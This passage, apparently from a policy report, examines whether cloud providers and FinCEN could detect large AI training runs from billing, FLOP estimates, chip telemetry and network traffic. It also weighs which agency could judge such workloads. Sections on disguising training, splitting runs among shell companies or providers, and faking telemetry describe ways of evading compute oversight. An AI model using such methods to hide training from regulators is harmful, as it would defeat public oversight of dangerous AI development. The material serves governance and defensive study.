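| Code, training data and model settings | No | Does not apply |

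The quantities on a bill are more reliable than the name on it, because a customer can invent a company but cannot easily make the use of 10,000 chips look like the use of 100. Providers also meter the data entering and leaving their data centres, and they know which machines can communicate with one another and so could be working on the same job.

### How much computing a customer has used

The least certain part of a customer's FLOP total is the speed at which its chips work. Training runs fall well short of the H100's peak of about 989 trillion operations a second because chips spend time waiting for data. The share of the peak that they achieve is their utilisation. At 40%, 10,000 H100s rented for 90 days perform:

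10,000 chips × 989 × 10¹² operations per second × 0.40 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The provider knows everything in this calculation except the utilisation, which makes a large difference:

| Utilisation | Total after 90 days | Day on which the total passes 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 59 |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 30 |
| 60% | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 20 |

This customer passes a threshold of 10²⁵ in every case, so the uncertainty affects only when the provider reports. For a smaller customer, it could affect whether the provider has to report at all. Harrow Lane Research, the invented start-up with 4,000 chips, would reach 1.2 × 10²⁵ at 40% utilisation but only about 6 × 10²⁴ at 20%.

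Readings from the chips can narrow the range, but they need careful interpretation. Nvidia's standard utilisation counter records how much of the time a chip is active, not how close it comes to its peak speed. The H100 is also about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a provider that doesn't know which format the customer uses could misjudge the number of operations by a factor of two. Specialists' figures can also be hard to reconcile. Heim and colleagues wrote that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to perform 10²⁶ operations. At the H100's peak 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations a second, that many chips would perform 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in the same time and at the same utilisation.

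Congress could avoid most of these disputes by fixing an assumed utilisation for each type of chip. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁵ FLOP equals about 7 million H100-hours, which a provider could calculate from its billing records. Inefficient developers would reach the reporting threshold slightly before they had used 10²⁵ FLOP and efficient ones slightly after, but the threshold would be clear to everyone.

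The total covers all the computation the customer ran, so it is only an upper limit on the size of any one training run. A customer that used 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP may have trained one large model, several small ones or none.

### Why training and running a model can look alike

Training and inference use the same chips and consist mostly of the same arithmetic. Both pass data forward through the model. Training also works backwards through it to calculate how each internal number contributed to the error, and this backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

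A very large training run also has recognisable patterns of chip use and network traffic. Heim and colleagues expected one in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to or from the internet. A chatbot service, by contrast, constantly exchanges data with its users, and its load rises and falls with demand.

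Other jobs are harder to classify. A company may use a finished model to process a huge archive of documents, which produces a steady load without any users. In reinforcement learning, a common way to improve a trained model, the model produces many answers and software then adjusts it based on their scores. Producing the answers is inference, so a provider might see long stretches that look like a chatbot at work, interrupted by short periods of training. Weather forecasts and physics simulations can also keep a large cluster busy for days.

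### How well software can tell the difference

Researchers have trained software to classify workloads from readings like those in the first table. Heim and colleagues describe earlier work in which software distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, using MIT data on more than 3,000 jobs. They warn that such studies used few hardware set-ups and that the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, so real customers' jobs would vary more. They also think a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

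More recent experiments have done better. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine standard readings from Nvidia chips once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, covering training, inference and other work such as cryptocurrency mining and video processing. Their software distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, and mistook 3.06% of non-training work for training.

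Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, identified workloads without using the chip's own readings. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of the current. Their software sorted these into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model, probably because the chip was then mostly moving data instead of calculating.

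These results are good, but they come from small experiments. Gargiulo and Kulp tested one chip and Rahman and Tajdari at most eight at a time, while a frontier training run uses tens of thousands. Larger runs may be easier to recognise, since Rahman and Tajdari found training on several chips harder to disguise than training on one. A provider would still need to test the software on its own customers' jobs before relying on it.

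False alarms would also make up a large share of alerts, even with a low error rate, because most customers are not training large models. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large rentals, of which 50 are training runs, and the error rates from Rahman and Tajdari's experiment apply to whole rentals. The software would flag about 49 of the 50 training runs and 29 of the other 950 rentals, so more than a third of its 78 alerts would be wrong. That is acceptable if the provider responds to an alert by calling the customer, but not if each alert automatically produces a report to the government.

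Both teams also tried to disguise training as something else. Their software generally recognised disguises similar to those it had learned from, but it was less reliable against some new ones. However, the disguises in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests cut training speed by between 28% and 69%, which would raise the cost of a $17 million job to roughly $24 million to $55 million.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy use gives the monitor a lasting advantage, since training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it. A provider cannot apply this ratio directly, though, because it doesn't know how much text the customer has processed.

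All this assumes the readings are genuine. A cloud provider can usually trust its own equipment, but a company that trains models in its own data centre could send a regulator false readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that today's chips provide few readings an outsider can trust, and looks for signals in their timing and memory behaviour that would still be useful if the owner were uncooperative. Readings from an external power probe would be harder to fake, but the regulator would need physical access to the data centre and probably a continuous presence there.

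Even perfect software of this kind would show only that a customer was training a model, which is legal and common. Training a model on virus genomes could draw the same power for the same number of hours as training one on recipes.

### What confidential computing hides

On an ordinary rental, the provider runs the software underneath the customer's and could technically look at the customer's data. Providers promise not to do so without permission, except to keep the machines working or obey a legal order. With confidential computing, the customer's code runs in a protected area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents the provider cannot read. According to Heim and colleagues, Nvidia's H100 and some server processors from AMD and Intel have this feature.

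Confidential computing hides the customer's code, training data and model from the cloud provider. The provider can still see the number of chips, the hours of use, the power drawn and the volume of data going in and out, so it could still file an automatic report based on FLOP. But if an investigator had a warrant for the contents of the job, the provider might have nothing readable to hand over.

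The same technology could help customers prove what they are doing. The chip can sign a statement about the code it ran, so a hospital might show, without revealing any patient's records, that it had not used a particular dataset. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that these techniques still needed full validation in commercial use. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) reports an estimate that building them into chips and servers would take two to four years. Until these proofs are available, providers would have to accept most explanations from customers with confidential workloads on trust.

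### Training runs split among accounts and providers

A developer can split a training run into stages, with a different account or provider for each, or run several parts at once in different places. Seferis and Fist argue that the government could probably detect both. They reached this conclusion by reasoning, not by experiment, and they assume that fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs, that these providers identify their customers, and that they report large jobs to one another or to a central body.

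The method first compares each job with three limits: total operations, operations per second and the speed of the connections between machines. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as possible training. The limit on total operations is set below the legal threshold, for example at 10²⁴ when the threshold is 10²⁶, so that it includes the parts of a larger run. The method then adds up a customer's jobs if they follow one another, or if they run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the combined total or speed is too high, someone investigates.

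The limit on speed is the most useful of these, because a developer cannot avoid it by changing providers every few weeks. Seferis and Fist would set it low enough that training a frontier model without exceeding it would take at least three or four years. Performing 10²⁶ operations in three years takes about 2,700 H100s at 40% utilisation, so a customer renting more than that would attract attention, however short the rental. With a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the limit would fall to about 270 chips, and many more ordinary businesses would exceed it.

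A large chatbot service could also exceed all three limits and be misclassified as training. Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because they would rather inspect a harmless job than miss a dangerous one. They expect that few companies could afford jobs this large, which would keep the number of inspections manageable.

The method adds up the jobs of one identified customer, so it is weaker against a developer that splits a run among shell companies. Traffic between the companies' accounts might reveal the connection if the parts run at the same time, but may not if they run one after another. Detecting a split run therefore depends on ownership information as well as technical readings, and FinCEN has more experience with ownership than with computing.

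Traffic may also become a weaker clue. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that new training methods need much less communication between sites, which makes it more practical to split a training run among them. When INTELLECT-1 was trained over the internet, its sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. The model was small, with 10 billion parameters (its internal numbers), and was trained on about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of 10²⁵, so it is only limited evidence about frontier models. However, Seferis and Fist concede that their method would fail if developers could train the parts of a large model almost independently.

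### A suspicious customer with an ordinary workload

Shenzhen University's rental of restricted Nvidia chips from Amazon shows the difference between a suspicious customer and a suspicious workload. Reuters reported in August 2024 that the university had bought access to A100 and H100 chips through an intermediary for 200,000 yuan (about $28,000). The arrangement was apparently legal under the export rules of the time.

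At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, $28,000 pays for 14,000 hours, or about six chips for 90 days. At 40% utilisation, that is around 2 × 10²² FLOP, one five-hundredth of a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Six chips is also far below the roughly 760 at which BIS's November 2026 rule begins to apply to foreign data centres. Many universities rent a few chips for research, so Amazon would have had little reason to notice the job itself. Only the customer's identity could have seemed suspicious, and to learn it Amazon would have had to ask the intermediary whom it was buying for.

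In the opposite case, a hypothetical American company openly trains a model to design viruses. Better identity checks would not help find such a company.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, says one benefit of leaving cloud access unregulated is that it gives the US government "a window into" Chinese technology companies' activities. The Shenzhen case gives reason to doubt how much the government sees, since the public learned of the rental from Chinese procurement documents and not from an American provider. Issues in Science and Technology similarly describes what providers know about their customers as "informal awareness", which they have no binding duty to share with the government.

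BIS's November rule mostly doesn't require judging workloads, but its exemption for commercial recommender systems does. *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, 2026) describes these systems as basing their suggestions on past purchases, searches and demographic details. To rely on the exemption, a data centre needs to know what its customer's software does, and it may not be able to tell that from chip counts and power readings.

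### The doubt about FinCEN's expertise

Suppose FinCEN receives a report that a customer used 10,000 H100 GPUs for 90 days, with steady power use and little internet traffic. An analyst trained on financial crime could trace the payments and look up the customer's owners, but would not know whether the job was unusual or why it might be dangerous.

An analyst reading bank reports can compare a customer with thousands of similar businesses, and decades of prosecutions have shown which patterns tend to indicate crime. Neither kind of evidence exists for large training runs. If only 20 customers pass the threshold in a year, there are too few to compare usefully, and there is no series of convictions from which to learn what a dangerous run looks like beforehand. AI therefore has no agreed list of warning signs like those FinCEN publishes for banks. Most of the signs that Egan and Heim suggest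 concern the customer rather than the workload.

Providers could supply some of the missing knowledge, because their engineers understand what jobs of this size normally involve and would write the narrative in each report. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google also develop their own AI models, so they would sometimes be deciding whether a competitor's work looked suspicious. A regulator without technical staff would find it hard to tell a real concern from a self-interested one.

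### Checks that need no knowledge of AI

A defender of FinCEN could reply that the agency doesn't need to understand AI to check who owns a customer and where its money comes from. This argument is convincing for front companies and sanctions evasion. An analyst would find Harrow Lane's unnamed investors just as suspicious if the company were buying aircraft parts.

Some of these checks need a little technical knowledge. An analyst checking whether an order fits a customer's business may not know whether 4,000 chips is reasonable for a drug company or a film studio. BIS or the providers could write a short guide to typical orders, which would probably be enough.

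The reply does not work for a customer with nothing to hide about its finances. FinCEN's financial skills are of little use if the scheme is meant to find dangerous models made by reputable companies. The agency's suitability therefore depends heavily on whether Congress is mainly worried about export controls or about the models themselves.

### The cryptocurrency precedent

FinCEN has learned to analyse an unfamiliar technology before. It published guidance on virtual-currency businesses in 2013 and a detailed list of warning signs for virtual-currency crime in 2019. In an October 2021 study of ransomware, it examined 177 digital-wallet addresses from SARs and identified about $5.2 billion in outgoing bitcoin payments that might be connected with ransoms.

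But cryptocurrency still involved moving money from one party to another, which FinCEN's analysts already understood how to follow. Many cryptocurrencies record every payment on a public ledger, and private companies sell software for tracing these payments. A training run leaves no public record, and following the money that paid for it doesn't reveal what the model can do.

FinCEN also took six years to get from the 2013 guidance to the 2019 list. If training compute doubles every six to twelve months, as Egan and Heim expected, it would double at least six times in that time, and warning signs based on the first year's training runs would be badly out of date. The precedent suggests that FinCEN could eventually learn to trace payments for compute, including those in cryptocurrency, but it provides little evidence about whether FinCEN could assess a workload.

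### Giving the technical work to another body

FinCEN could leave the technical questions to a technical body, as it leaves most examinations to the banking regulators and the IRS. That body would write the indicators of suspicious AI workloads, examine providers and read the technical part of each report they file, while FinCEN dealt with owners and payments. The 2023 notice on export controls already combined BIS's knowledge of controlled goods with FinCEN's knowledge of financial warning signs.

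The Bank Secrecy Act lets the Treasury delegate its powers to "an appropriate supervising agency", but no federal agency supervises cloud companies the way banking regulators supervise banks. Congress would probably have to name one.

It is also unclear which agency has the necessary knowledge. BIS understands chips, but ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* criticised the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for its "somewhat circular" definition of the models it covered. The only explicit technical threshold ChinaTalk found was a minimum of tens of billions of parameters. Cloud providers normally cannot count a model's parameters without looking at the customer's code or data, so they would have found the threshold hard to apply. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, told BIS that controlling the development of large models through cloud providers would raise many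 technical and policy challenges.

NIST has experience testing AI systems, but testing a finished model is different from recognising one during training, and NIST does not normally inspect companies. The Department of Energy's national laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers, and their staff know what many kinds of computing job look like, but the laboratories do not regulate cloud providers. The objection about expertise therefore applies to every candidate, though not equally. BIS and NIST would each start with some of the experts needed, while FinCEN would have to hire or borrow nearly all of them.

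Dividing the work could also cause delays. A provider with the same deadline as a bank could take 30 days to file a SAR. If FinCEN then took two weeks to pass it to the technical body, almost half of a 90-day training run would be over before anyone qualified had read the report. Sending each report to both agencies at once would avoid the two-week delay, and FinCEN would then contribute mainly its records of payments and owners.
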